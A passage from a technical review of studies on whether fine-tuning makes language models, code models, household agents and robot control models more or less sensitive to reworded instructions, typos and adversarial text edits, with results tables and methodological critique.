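In Choi's main task, the model ranks passages by how well they answer a search query, answering "Relevant" or "Irrelevant" for each one. The 10,000 training examples come from MS MARCO, a large collection of web searches. For each of 5,000 queries, Choi took one passage that people had judged relevant and one that a keyword search had returned but nobody had judged relevant.

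Choi used LoRA to fine-tune instruction-following Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, then had each one reorder 100 candidate passages per test query under ten new paraphrased instructions. GPT-5.5 drafted the paraphrases, and Choi screened them by hand and finalized the list before testing any model. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the first ten. Choi ranked passages by the log-probability of "Relevant" minus that of "Irrelevant", so badly formatted answers can't affect the score.

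One training instruction simply asks whether the passage answers the query. Another adds a detailed definition of relevance, which rules out passages that are on the right topic but don't give the answer. Choi repeated the test on two models from other developers, Gemma-2 and Mistral. The standard deviation of the score across the ten test instructions was:

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning, short instruction | After tuning, detailed instruction |
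|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

Fine-tuning lowered sensitivity in the two smaller Qwen3 models, and the 95 per cent intervals for all four reductions exclude zero. Before tuning, the 1.7B model scored 0.20 under its worst instruction and 0.48 under its best. After tuning with the short instruction, its scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.55. The spread shrank mainly because the model improved most under the instructions where it had scored poorly.

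At 8B, the effect of fine-tuning on sensitivity depends on the training instruction. The interval for the change in sensitivity runs from −0.0151 to +0.0032 with the short instruction and from −0.0073 to +0.0166 with the detailed one. Both intervals include zero, so neither change is reliable on its own, but the difference between them is reliable, at 0.0103 with an interval from 0.0021 to 0.0173. The difference can be more certain than either change because both changes use the same measurement of the starting checkpoint, and the uncertainty in that measurement cancels out in the subtraction. The difference had the same sign in all three training runs, and a third instruction of intermediate length differed from the short one by almost the same amount.

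The 8B model improved under all ten test instructions when it was trained with the short instruction. When it was trained with the detailed one, it improved under eight and got worse under two. One of those two was a one-line question about whether the passage answers the query, where its score fell from 0.702 to 0.690 even though its average rose from 0.710 to 0.729. A team that trains with a long, careful instruction and later shortens it to save money could therefore lose some of the improvement. The training instructions differ in both length and strictness, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

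The effect also does not appear in every model of this size. Gemma-2 9B showed a smaller difference in the same direction in all three runs, but the interval includes zero. Mistral 7B showed no such difference, and its sensitivity hardly changed with either instruction.

*PAFT* (2025), a study of a remedy described later, agrees with the results for the smaller models. The standard deviation across prompts fell from 8.38 for the base model to 4.78 after tuning with one fixed prompt.

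### One model under two scoring methods

Choi also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 20,000 examples from ESCI, a collection of Amazon product searches, and scored the same models with both free generation and likelihood scoring. The standard deviation of accuracy across ten instructions was:

| Scoring method | Before tuning | Tuned with instruction 1 | Tuned with instruction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
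| Likelihood | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

Fine-tuning raised sensitivity when measured by free generation, but lowered it slightly or left it unchanged when measured by likelihood scoring. Formatting errors can't explain the disagreement, because 99.8 per cent of the generated answers were valid labels. Average accuracy rose by between 1.4 and 1.9 points under both methods. Choi gives no confidence intervals for the standard deviations used to measure sensitivity, and differences this small may be noise.

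Another problem with the free-generation figures is that the ten test instructions include the one used for training, unlike in the MS MARCO experiment. The model tuned with instruction 1 scored 70.3 per cent under that instruction and between 65.7 and 68.3 per cent under the other nine. If instruction 1 is left out, the standard deviation of the published averages falls from about 0.012 before tuning to 0.008 after it. The apparent rise for this model therefore came from unusually good results with a familiar instruction, not from failures with new ones. For the model tuned with instruction 10, the standard deviation still rises when its training instruction is left out, from about 0.012 to 0.015.

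A company that tests its own model should report the model's score on the training instruction separately. An unusually high score on one instruction raises the standard deviation as much as an equally unusual low score, but only the low score is a problem for users.

### Attacks on models from a public hub

Qin and colleagues worked out which of 45,688 text classifiers on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, came from which. They picked ten pairs, each with a fine-tuned classifier and its starting checkpoint. They ran six attack programs, including TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, on 100 texts from each of four collections of English film and product reviews. After fine-tuning, the attacks succeeded more often in all eight BERT-type pairs and less often in the two pairs that use Electra, a related model.

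Electra learns during pretraining to spot words that another network has swapped in. Qin and colleagues suggest that this resembles resisting an attack and may explain the fall. But the checkpoints had already gone through this pretraining before fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly explain why fine-tuning would make them more robust. Two pairs are also too few to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the task.

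The paper gives its main figure, 12.6 points, as the average rise both for all the models and for the BERT-type models, but its detailed results put the BERT average at 16.84. The two numbers are consistent if 12.6 is the average of all ten pairs, which would mean the two Electra pairs fell by about 4.4 points on average. The paper also gives two different figures, 71.3 and 78.57 per cent, for how often an attack that fooled the starting checkpoint also fooled the fine-tuned model.

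The choice of test texts is a more serious problem. The attacks test whether a model can still tell a positive English review from a negative one, but judging by their names, several of the fine-tuned models were made for other tasks or languages: one detects harassment in Spanish tweets, one sorts financial text by environmental, social and governance topics, and others work in Japanese or Chinese. The Spanish model and the topic classifier had the two largest rises, of more than 30 and 35 points. The average rise for the other six BERT pairs is below 12 points.

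A topic classifier has no labels for whether a film review is positive or negative, so its answers will seldom match the review's label, whether or not anyone has altered the text. Qin and colleagues' attack success rate makes this problem worse because it is the share of all altered texts that the model gets wrong, including texts it would have got wrong in their original wording. A model that guesses between two labels would have a rate of 50 per cent even if rewording had no effect on it. The average for the 20 models in the study was 52.7 per cent.

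The rise may therefore mainly reflect models losing an ability they no longer use. The success rate also rose in one pair where both models seem to judge the sentiment of reviews, but one pair isn't enough to support a general claim. A fairer test would attack each model with texts from a task that both models in the pair perform, and count only the texts that the model got right before the attack.

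### Effects on tasks outside the training data

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, also tested models on tasks other than the one used for fine-tuning, but gave both versions of each model the same task with valid labels. They fine-tuned four LLaMA-2 models on mathematics or programming, then measured how much accuracy the models lost under attack on three unrelated tasks: judging film reviews, spotting duplicate questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

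Four models, two kinds of training and three tasks give 24 comparisons. The loss was larger after fine-tuning in 17 of them, and the average loss rose from 21.5 to 27.0 points. The effect depended heavily on the task. The loss grew in all eight comparisons on film reviews but in only three of eight on duplicate questions.

Attacks designed to fool the 7B base model lowered its accuracy on film reviews by only 0.14 points before tuning, but by more than 34 points after either kind of training. Such a small initial loss suggests that the untuned model may have been close to guessing even on the unaltered reviews. The table of losses doesn't include accuracy on those reviews, so it can't be used to check this.

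These results matter to a company that fine-tunes a model for one job and then uses it for another. They don't show whether sensitivity rises or falls on the task the model was fine-tuned for.

### Altered descriptions of programming tasks

The largest reported improvement comes from models that write code. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, fine-tuned five models on 30,087 programming requests paired with answers, running one of the five at two levels of numerical precision. They tested the models on 161 problems from HumanEval, whose prompts describe a function in English and ask for the code. The altered versions of the prompts had typing errors, synonyms, different tenses, or wording from a translation into another language and back. The percentage of problems solved was:

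| Model | Before tuning, original | Before tuning, altered | After tuning, original | After tuning, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 1B | 15.3 | 3.0 | 21.3 | 17.9 |
| StarCoderBase 3B | 20.2 | 3.1 | 25.3 | 23.6 |
| CodeGen 2B | 14.3 | 4.7 | 13.8 | 14.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 28.7 | 3.2 | 35.4 | 25.4 |
| CodeLlama 7B, 16-bit | 28.6 | 3.1 | 37.9 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 49.4 | 20.2 | 51.5 | 45.2 |

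Before tuning, the models lost an average of 78.2 per cent of their score when the description changed. Ordinary tuning, with no deliberate changes to the training data, reduced the loss to 12.8 per cent, and tuning on altered descriptions reduced it to 8.2 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary tuning.

The starting figure may be so bad because the untuned models interpreted the altered descriptions correctly but produced output that the test program couldn't run. Romanou and colleagues found this kind of failure when a Qwen model copied broken spacing into its code.

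Several results fit this explanation. The smaller StarCoderBase model fell from 15.3 per cent to 2.3 with altered characters, 2.9 with altered words and 3.4 with altered sentences. A change of tense should be much easier to understand than scrambled letters, so the similar losses suggest a cause that has little to do with meaning. Four of the six rows also end up between 3.0 and 3.2 per cent, although those models solved between 15 and 29 per cent of the original problems.

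Fine-tuning tripled CodeGen's score on the altered prompts but didn't improve its score on the original ones. The training seems to have fixed something that was hurting the model on altered prompts, without making it better at programming. A check of sampled outputs also found eight syntax errors from CodeGen before fine-tuning and none after.

Memorization could also explain some of these results, since HumanEval is a widely used public benchmark. However, fine-tuning on other problems brought most of the scores on altered prompts close to those on the originals, so the models probably already had the ability to solve the HumanEval problems.

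Liu and colleagues didn't test either explanation. That would require counting how many of the failed programs run at all, correcting any layout errors and rescoring them. Until then, the fall from 78.2 to 12.8 per cent is good evidence that tuned models are more useful when descriptions vary, but weak evidence that tuning improved their understanding of reworded text. The training set was also broad, with tens of thousands of different tasks in several programming languages.

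### Typing errors before and after instruction tuning

Another comparison concerns instruction tuning, an earlier stage of training in which a developer turns a pretrained model into one that follows instructions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested nine base models and the instruction-tuned version of each across five tasks and 12 languages. They added typing errors that imitate slips on each language's keyboard, setting the number of errors at 10, 40 or 70 per cent of the number of words. They didn't change the instructions or any numbers, so the correct answers stayed the same.

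The tuned models did better on clean text but often lost at least as many points as the base models when the text contained errors. On school mathematics, for example, the tuned Gemma models' average score fell from about 48 to 33 per cent at the middle error rate. The paper's abstract says that instruction tuning may increase brittleness, while the results section concludes only that it doesn't improve robustness.

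The more cautious wording fits the data better because the comparison uses absolute losses in accuracy. The base models started from lower scores, so they could lose fewer points and still lose a larger share of their accuracy.

Instruction tuning covers a very wide range of tasks, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning on 5,000 customer messages. They are more useful for describing the starting checkpoint. A company that begins with an instruction-tuned model shouldn't assume that it already handles typos well.

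### Pronoun puzzles from 2020

The question is older than current chat models. Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, used puzzles in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", the pronoun refers to the son, but if "heavy" becomes "weak" it refers to the man. The researchers altered 285 such puzzles in seven ways that left the answer the same, and compared models with and without fine-tuning on similar puzzles. For four of the changes, the percentage of answers that stayed the same was:

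| Change | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym or new name | 68.4 | 86.0 | 68.8 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Names of the other gender | 88.4 | 89.7 | 61.3 | 97.4 | 92.9 |
| Active to passive | 79.6 | 80.5 | 79.1 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Added relative clause | 83.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 92.2 | 91.1 |

Across all seven changes, the average for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, rose from 79.3 to 95.2 per cent, slightly above the figure for people. Its accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 69.8 to 88.4 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from a change in the scoring method. The untuned model replaced the pronoun with the name it assigned the higher probability, while the tuned one used a classifier that compared two ways of completing the sentence. BERT used the same method before and after tuning and gained less, going from 81.4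 to 85.1 per cent.

RoBERTa was tuned on about 40,000 puzzles that people wrote for the purpose and a program filtered to remove easy ones. When Abdou and colleagues repeated the tuning with smaller sets, the model scored close to chance after training on 160 or 640 puzzles. With about 2,600, it beat the untuned model by a wide margin, and larger sets brought smaller gains.

### The measure and the starting checkpoint

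Whether fine-tuning raised or lowered BERT's sensitivity depends on the measure. The model's answers became more stable, but the average loss of accuracy after rewording grew from 1.3 to 2.8 points.

Each puzzle has two possible answers, so every changed answer goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Before tuning, 18.6 per cent of the answers changed and accuracy fell by 1.3 points, so about 9.9 per cent went from right to wrong and 8.7 per cent from wrong to right. After tuning, these shares fell to about 8.8 and 6.0 per cent. The tuned model lost fewer right answers, but it also gained fewer by luck, and the second decrease was larger. The drop in accuracy therefore grew to about 2.8 points, which taken alone makes fine-tuning look harmful, even though fewer answers changed.

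The choice of measure can't explain all the disagreement. Choi measured every model on MS MARCO by standard deviation and still found that it fell a lot in some and barely changed in others.

The strength of the starting checkpoint explains more of this. Among the Qwen3 models, the most sensitive before tuning improved the most, and the least sensitive had little room to improve. But the starting value isn't the only factor, since Mistral 7B started with a higher standard deviation than Qwen3 8B and barely changed.

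Comparing a fine-tuned model with a weak starting checkpoint can also make fine-tuning look harmful, because a checkpoint that is close to guessing has almost no accuracy to lose when texts are attacked. The same checkpoint can make fine-tuning look helpful in a test of reworded instructions.

All these studies used open models with no more than 14 billion parameters. If a company starts from a much stronger model, Choi's results at 8B are probably a better guide than those at 1.7B. It should expect little improvement in sensitivity to the instruction, and some risk of harm.

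### What was reworded, and whether it varied in training

It might seem that fine-tuning makes models steadier when the instruction changes and more fragile when the content does. The studies don't divide that neatly:

| Study | Part changed in the test | Variety of that part in training | Sensitivity after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi | Instruction | None | Lower in small models, unclear at 8B |
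| Liu and colleagues | Description of the task | High | Much lower |
| Abdou and colleagues | Text of the puzzle | High for names, low for passives | Mostly lower |
| Zhao and colleagues | Content | High, across many tasks | About the same or higher |
| Asante and colleagues | Content of unrelated tasks | Tasks absent | Higher in 17 of 24 comparisons |
| Qin and colleagues | English reviews | Often absent | Higher in eight of ten pairs |

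Sensitivity rose most clearly in the two studies that tested models outside the task they were tuned for. It usually fell when the test matched the training task, even if the content changed. *Rigel-Ladon* fits this pattern, since its tuned classifier lost fewer points to random character edits than the released model did.

The pronoun puzzles allow a closer look at variety because the kind of change differs while the model, training and measure stay the same. The tuned models were least accurate on passives and relative clauses. Abdou and colleagues found passives in only about 5 per cent of RoBERTa's training puzzles and relative clauses in about 6.5 per cent. For BERT, stability under added relative clauses even fell slightly. These results fit the idea that fine-tuning helps mainly with the kinds of variation in the training data. However, people were also least consistent on these two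 changes, so the sentences may simply be harder.

Liu and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by tuning each model once on the original descriptions and once on altered ones. The altered descriptions reduced the average loss from 12.8 to 8.2 per cent, but the loss for DeepSeek-Coder, one of the stronger models, rose from 12.2 to 15.2 per cent. Varying the descriptions seems to help on average, but much less than the tuning itself did.

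Choi's smaller models are the main evidence against the idea that a model becomes sensitive to whatever stays fixed in training. They were trained on one instruction, repeated 10,000 times per pass through the data, and afterwards they handled new instructions better, possibly because they had learned to judge relevance whatever the instruction said. If so, they would also judge relevance when asked to do something else. Choi used only instructions with the same meaning, which can't reveal this fault. A simple check is to ask the tuned model a different question about the same passages, such as whether they are in English, and see whether it still judges relevance.

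The pronoun puzzles include such a check, since they come in pairs that differ in one phrase and have opposite answers. A model that ignores the phrase can get only one of each pair right. The tuned RoBERTa model did almost as well as people on complete pairs, so it hadn't become stable by ignoring the words that matter.

The company's classifier always receives the same instruction, and the form's button has made its customers' wording uniform too. These studies tested those two conditions least. Household agents and robots trained on a few fixed commands are a closer match to the classifier, because the repeated wording is itself the command.

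## Agents, robots and database tools trained on a few fixed phrasings

Database tools, household agents and robots are often trained on requests that follow a few fixed patterns. Changing a single noun in a request can then make a system that almost always succeeded fail almost every time.

### Questions that repeat the column names

A text-to-SQL model turns an English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. It has to work out which tables and columns the question refers to. Spider, a widely used benchmark, has 7,000 training questions about 146 databases and 1,034 development questions about 20 others, so memorizing the training databases doesn't help. Most of the questions, however, name tables and columns exactly as the database does, so a model can often find the right column by looking for the same word. But someone who has never seen the database may ask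 about "clients" when the table is called "customers".

Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution*, tested what happens without this help. Four computer-science graduate students replaced the database's own terms in the questions with common synonyms, about one per question, so that the correct query stayed the same. They chose the synonyms separately for each subject. "Flight code" can stand for "flight number", for example, although "code" and "number" are not synonyms elsewhere. Native English speakers reviewed the result, called Spider-Syn. For models trained on Spider, the percentage of correct queries was:

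| Model | Spider | Spider-Syn |
|---|---|---|
| GNN | 48.5 | 23.6 |
| IRNet | 53.2 | 28.4 |
| RAT-SQL | 62.7 | 33.6 |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 69.7 | 48.2 |

The students left 161 of the development questions unchanged, so the whole loss comes from the other 873, on which the best model lost about 25 points. Most of its new errors were in the parts of the query that name tables and columns. Its score for the part that groups results by a column fell from 0.82 to 0.55, while its score for combining conditions with "and" or "or" stayed at 0.98.

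When Gan and colleagues had a program replace the same kinds of words with substitutes chosen to cause errors, the best model's accuracy fell to 48.8 per cent, a slightly smaller drop than the students' everyday synonyms caused. A cruder search lowered it to 38.0 per cent, but with substitutes no reader would accept, such as "trajectory" for "courses".

The study also comes close to isolating uniform wording as the cause of the drop. Gan and colleagues retrained the best model on Spider-Syn's 7,000 training questions, which have the same databases and correct queries as Spider's and differ only in wording. It scored 67.8 per cent on Spider and 59.9 on Spider-Syn, a drop of 7.9 points instead of 21.5. Some of the improvement comes from familiarity, because 35 per cent of the substitutions in the development questions also occur in the training questions.

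A second experiment changed the column names given to the model without retraining it. When a question contained a listed synonym for a column, a program renamed the column to that synonym in the model's input. Accuracy on Spider-Syn rose from 48.2 to 62.6 per cent, recovering two thirds of the loss, so the model could evidently write many of these queries once the words matched again. However, the list contained the exact synonyms used in the test. With a list built automatically from word embeddings, accuracy reached only 56.0 per cent.

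All these models include a step that explicitly matches words in the question to names in the database, so some of their dependence on exact words comes from their design. A current language model fine-tuned for the same job may lose much less accuracy when the wording changes. A developer can test this by replacing column names in held-out questions with the terms users prefer.

### Household agents that pass over the right object

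ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent does household tasks. The agent reads a description of what is in view and gives one command at a time, such as opening a drawer or taking a book, for up to 50 steps. The instructions come from 12 templates, two for each of six kinds of task. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALFWorld-Para, which rewords 226 of these instructions in 29 ways. For example, rewording the action in "Put a book in sidetable" gives "set a book in the sidetable", and rewording the objects gives "put a novel in the end table".

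Gemini 3 Flash wrote the rewordings, and a language model filtered them. Three people then checked a sample of 328, and after a review of their disagreements, 97.3 per cent of the sample had kept its meaning. The researchers deliberately kept a few very rare synonyms, such as "cackleberry" for an egg. Some action rewordings are very indirect. For example, "Is the book in the sidetable yet?" could be read as a plain question rather than a command. Such indirect forms caused the largest losses among the action changes.

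The fine-tuned agents are Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, which learned the game through one of four reinforcement-learning methods: PPO, GRPO, GiGPO and StraTA. The researchers compared them with larger general models that worked from a prompt alone. The percentage of tasks completed was:

| Model | Original instruction | Action reworded, object names kept | Object names replaced by synonyms | All rewordings |
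|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untuned | 24.2 | 22.5 | 4.4 | 15.3 |
| PPO 7B | 86.0 | 73.5 | 10.6 | 49.8 |
| GRPO 7B | 75.8 | 68.4 | 19.7 | 50.9 |
| GiGPO 7B | 95.8 | 89.2 | 12.1 | 61.8 |
| StraTA 7B | 92.1 | 89.6 | 15.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3 14B, prompted | 82.1 | 77.5 | 31.7 | 60.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B, prompted | 80.7 | 76.5 | 44.2 | 63.8 |

GiGPO 7B leads Qwen3 14B by 13.7 points on the original instructions but by only 1.7 on the rewordings. The prompted models also scored lower on the rewordings, so a drop in the last column is not evidence that fine-tuning caused it. The tuned agents differ in which rewordings they fail on. They handled new verbs, new sentence structures and added description such as "hardcover book" well, but almost always failed when a synonym replaced an object's name.

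The untuned 7B model had the same weakness, so the table isn't evidence that tuning created it. When synonyms replaced the object names, the untuned model's success fell by 80 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for GiGPO. A more elaborate prompt raised the untuned model's score on the original instructions to 54.0, but its success still fell by 87 per cent with synonyms. GiGPO training added 67 points when the instruction used the game's own names for objects, but only 8 when it used synonyms.

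One possible explanation is that training on so few templates erased what the model had learned about synonyms. To check this, Kim and colleagues gave each model the 111 replacement names from the test, one at a time, and asked it to pick the matching item from a list of all 82 object types in the game, wording the question five different ways. The 7B models were right nearly 80 per cent of the time both before and after tuning, compared with 1.2 per cent for guessing. Most instructions name an item and a place to put it. If a model's errors on the two names are independent, it can match both about 61 per cent of the time. Tuned 7B agents completed fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks, so gaps in vocabulary account for only part of the failures.

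The researchers then looked at every step in which the target item was in view and counted how often the agent took it. Tuned agents did so more than 90 per cent of the time when the instruction used the original name, but only 20 to 56 per cent of the time when it used a synonym. The untuned 7B model took the item 41.3 per cent of the time with synonyms, and some of the tuned agents did worse. This is the study's best evidence that tuning harmed the handling of synonyms rather than just failing to improve it. Because the measure counts steps, an agent that passes over the item several times before taking it also scores low.

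An agent looking for a "novel" can sometimes reasonably pass over a "book" it sees, because an unopened drawer might contain an object that the game calls "novel". The matching test removes this doubt by listing every object type in the game.

### A program that translates the names

The same researchers' remedy, BINDIntent, is a separate program that decides when the search has gone on long enough. It uses word embeddings to measure the distance between the instruction's word and each object name seen so far. At first it accepts only identical words, and with each step it tolerates a greater distance. From the distances seen so far, it estimates p, the probability that a new object would be a worse match than the best one found. If k places remain unopened, the probability that the best match will stay the best is:

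P = pᵏ

With p = 0.95, P is 0.36 when 20 places remain and 0.77 when five remain. The program changes "novel" to "book" in the instruction at a random step, chosen so that the probability of having made the change always equals the highest P so far. The agent then continues with its weights unchanged.

With this help, GiGPO 7B's success rate rose from 12.1 to 57.6 per cent on tasks that used synonyms, and from 61.8 to 77.4 per cent across all rewordings. The other tuned agents gained between 17.5 and 49.1 percentage points on synonyms, and the program added about 0.4 milliseconds to each step. Only the instruction's wording changed, so the gain confirms that wording caused many of the failures.

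Waiting before replacing a word proved important. A version that immediately swapped in the closest name seen so far reached 41.9 per cent success on synonyms, but it cut GiGPO's success on instructions with the usual names from 89.2 to 62.5 per cent, because it often replaced a correct word before the object had come into view. Having the agent's own language model choose the match raised success on synonyms to only 23.9 per cent.

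A second text game, ScienceWorld, gave similar results. The tuned agents averaged 50.9 points on the original instructions, between 50.4 and 52.2 with reworded actions, and 29.9 when synonyms replaced the object names. BINDIntent added 7 to 10 points in the synonym test.

BINDIntent needs a set of named objects to match against, so it could help an assistant that looks up products in a catalogue, but not a classifier that has to recognize "end my subscription" as a cancellation. The study also includes no agents trained on varied instructions, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from the 12 templates and how much from the small models the agents started from.

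### Agents trained on one prompt format

An agent's prompt also describes the situation and lists the possible actions, and its layout can be as uniform as the wording of the user's request. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, trained agents by reinforcement learning with one layout and tested them with others. The original layout put the possible actions, the goal, the surroundings and the agent's belongings on separate lines. The second changed the order, the third put tags around each part, and the fourth turned everything into continuous prose. The agents played two text games, one about tidying a house and one about moving through a grid.

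In the household game, an agent based on Llama 7B succeeded 90 per cent of the time with the layout from its training and 72 to 79 per cent of the time with the other three. A change of layout could also make an agent inefficient. One agent repeated the same two actions four times before finishing the task.

For some smaller models the study includes results from before training, averaged over the four layouts. Flan-T5, a Google model, had 780 million parameters in this version:

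| Flan-T5 780M | Household game (%) | Grid game (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38 | 41 |
| Trained on one layout | 83 | 63 |
| Trained on all four | 87 | 85 |

Before training, its success did not differ detectably between layouts in either game. After training on one layout it did, with p-values of 0.045 and 0.0015. Training therefore made this model more successful but also more sensitive to layout. Choi's smaller models, which also trained on a single instruction, became less sensitive. Their scores were very uneven before training, whereas this model's were equally poor on every layout, so training could not make them more even. A much smaller Flan-T5 in the same study already had uneven scores before training.

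The last two rows of the table isolate the effect of variety, because the model and the number of training steps are the same in both. In the grid game, training on all four layouts instead of one raised average success by 22 points and removed the detectable differences between layouts, but the model had seen all four in training. In the household game, the model trained on four layouts succeeded 80 per cent of the time on a fifth layout that neither version had seen. Aissi and colleagues give no figure for the single-layout model on that test, so the experiment doesn't show how much variety helps with a new layout.

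They also added a term to the training objective that makes the model's internal representations of the same situation more similar across layouts. On the fifth layout, this raised success from 80 to 86 per cent for the 780M model and from 77 to 92 per cent for the smallest one.

### One word in a robot's instruction

Many current robots run on *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Developers usually take a model trained on images and text, then fine-tune it on demonstrations labelled with instructions. LIBERO, a standard benchmark, has 130 simulated tabletop tasks, each with one fixed instruction.

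Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, measured how much a small edit changes a robot's success. They used two released models: π0.5, fine-tuned on 40 of the LIBERO tasks, and π0, fine-tuned on demonstrations from a different robot arm. The robot attempted each task at least 50 times per wording, with the same arrangements of objects for each. Three of the largest differences were:

| Model | Wording that works | Success (%) | Wording that fails | Success (%) |
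|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | switch on the stove | 100 | switch on the hot plate | 2 |
| π0.5 | fire up the stove | 100 | turn on the stove | 6 |
| π0 | purple eggplant goes on the sponge | 69 | the same without "purple" | 8 |

"Hot plate" is a loose synonym for "stove", and some LIBERO scenes also contain a dinner plate, but an instruction to switch it on rules out the dinner plate. The second pair is harder to explain away because the plainer wording is the one that fails. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0.5's score by 56 points and π0's by 19. Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised π0's score by 44 points, which suggests that how words are split into tokens plays a part. Few of these effects follow a simple rule. Adding "purple" before "eggplant" raised the score by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

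For π0.5, Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs of wordings and counted a difference if it was at least 18 points and statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. On tuned tasks, 44 per cent of the pairs differed, compared with 5 per cent on other tasks. They didn't correct for the number of tests, and note that chance would produce about 21 significant results among 426 pairs. Chance could therefore explain all of the differences on other tasks, but not the 44 per cent on tuned tasks.

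The Bonferroni correction described earlier would require a p-value below 0.05 / 426, or about 0.00012. With 50 attempts per wording and success rates near 50 per cent, two wordings would have to differ by about 39 points to pass. The stove results and the 56-point loss from "dish" pass easily, but many of the smaller differences would not. A language model proposed the synonym pairs after reading earlier scores for many wordings, so the 44 per cent measures how often a well-informed search succeeded and doesn't apply to ordinary pairs of synonyms.

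Watts and Cui also removed examples whose wording might have been unclear. A word like "bottle" can fit several objects on the table, so a robot that picks the wrong one hasn't necessarily misread the instruction. Of the 23 groups of wordings with significant differences for π0.5, they dropped eight because the ambiguous wording did worse. They kept groups where the ambiguous wording did better, since ambiguity can't explain an advantage. The percentages for all 426 pairs may still include some unclear wordings.

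In another test, a language model rewrote whole instructions to make them needlessly convoluted. π0.5's success rate fell from 97 to 47 per cent on ten tasks it had been tuned on, and from 52 to 48 per cent on 18 tasks outside its fine-tuning data. With the convoluted instructions, it therefore did no better on the tuned tasks than on the others, although the two groups may differ in difficulty. Watts and Cui suggest that the model attends to language only where training has taught it to. They did not test π0.5 before its LIBERO fine-tuning, so the comparison is indirect evidence about what fine-tuning changed.

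Wording also mattered on the unfamiliar tasks, even though performance there was stable. Searching for the best instruction for each task raised success from 52 to 66 per cent. For π0, a similar search cut the gap between tasks with familiar and unfamiliar nouns from 21 points to 3. Much of the apparent inability to handle new objects came from how the instructions described them. Developers had already trained this version of π0 on rephrased instructions, but it was still sensitive to wording.

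### Rewriting the instruction before the robot moves

The same study's remedy leaves the robot's model unchanged. Watts and Cui scored thousands of wordings and had Claude, Anthropic's language model, condense the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" rather than changing it to "dish". A language model then uses these rules to rewrite each new instruction once before the robot starts.

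The rewording rules raised success with naturally worded instructions from 93.6 to 97.8 per cent on ten LIBERO tasks that were in the fine-tuning data but had not been used to write the rules. They did not change success on ten tasks outside the fine-tuning data. Replacing "hot plate" and "burner" with "stove" raised success by 45 percentage points on about nine of the 200 test instructions. If all nine belonged to the fine-tuned tasks, that rule would account for about 4.1 of the 4.2 points gained.

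For π0, the researchers also collected instructions from 37 survey submissions. Respondents watched a video of each task and wrote how they would ask for it. The robot succeeded on 23 per cent of attempts with these instructions, and on about 28 per cent after Claude rewrote them using the rules. The rules' advantage over a plain request to rephrase was roughly half that gain. Rewriting takes about 3 to 20 seconds, depending on the language model, which may be acceptable before a long task but not for a quick command. All the tests took place in simulation.

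### Robots that ignore the instruction

A robot can also pass a rewording test by ignoring the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the robot still picked up the dressing. When the researchers removed the dressing, the arm closed on the empty space where the bottle usually stood. LIBERO's test tasks repeat its training tasks with only tiny changes in the objects' positions, so a memorized movement is often enough to succeed. The paper illustrates these cases but gives no success rate for nonsense instructions. It also describes models both as extremely sensitive to paraphrasing and as stable under it only because they have overfitted.

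Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, give figures for ten models. Rewritten instructions lowered success by between 14 and 50 points, and by 25 on average. For three of the models, the percentages were:

| Model | Standard instruction | Rewritten instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 26.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 61.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 81.5 |

The paper describes the models as largely insensitive to language, because changing the camera angle or the arm's starting position hurt performance more. An average loss of 25 points from rewording is still large. Some of the rewrites are also strange, such as one that starts with "propel the flat surface used for holding food" where the original asks the robot to push a plate.

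The description fits OpenVLA-OFT best. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, its success on a set of grocery-picking tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different item from the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the robot usually fetched the original item. They report that removing the instruction caused a significant fall only on a set of long tasks. This is puzzling because all ten tasks in another LIBERO set share one scene, so a robot without an instruction would have to guess which one to do.

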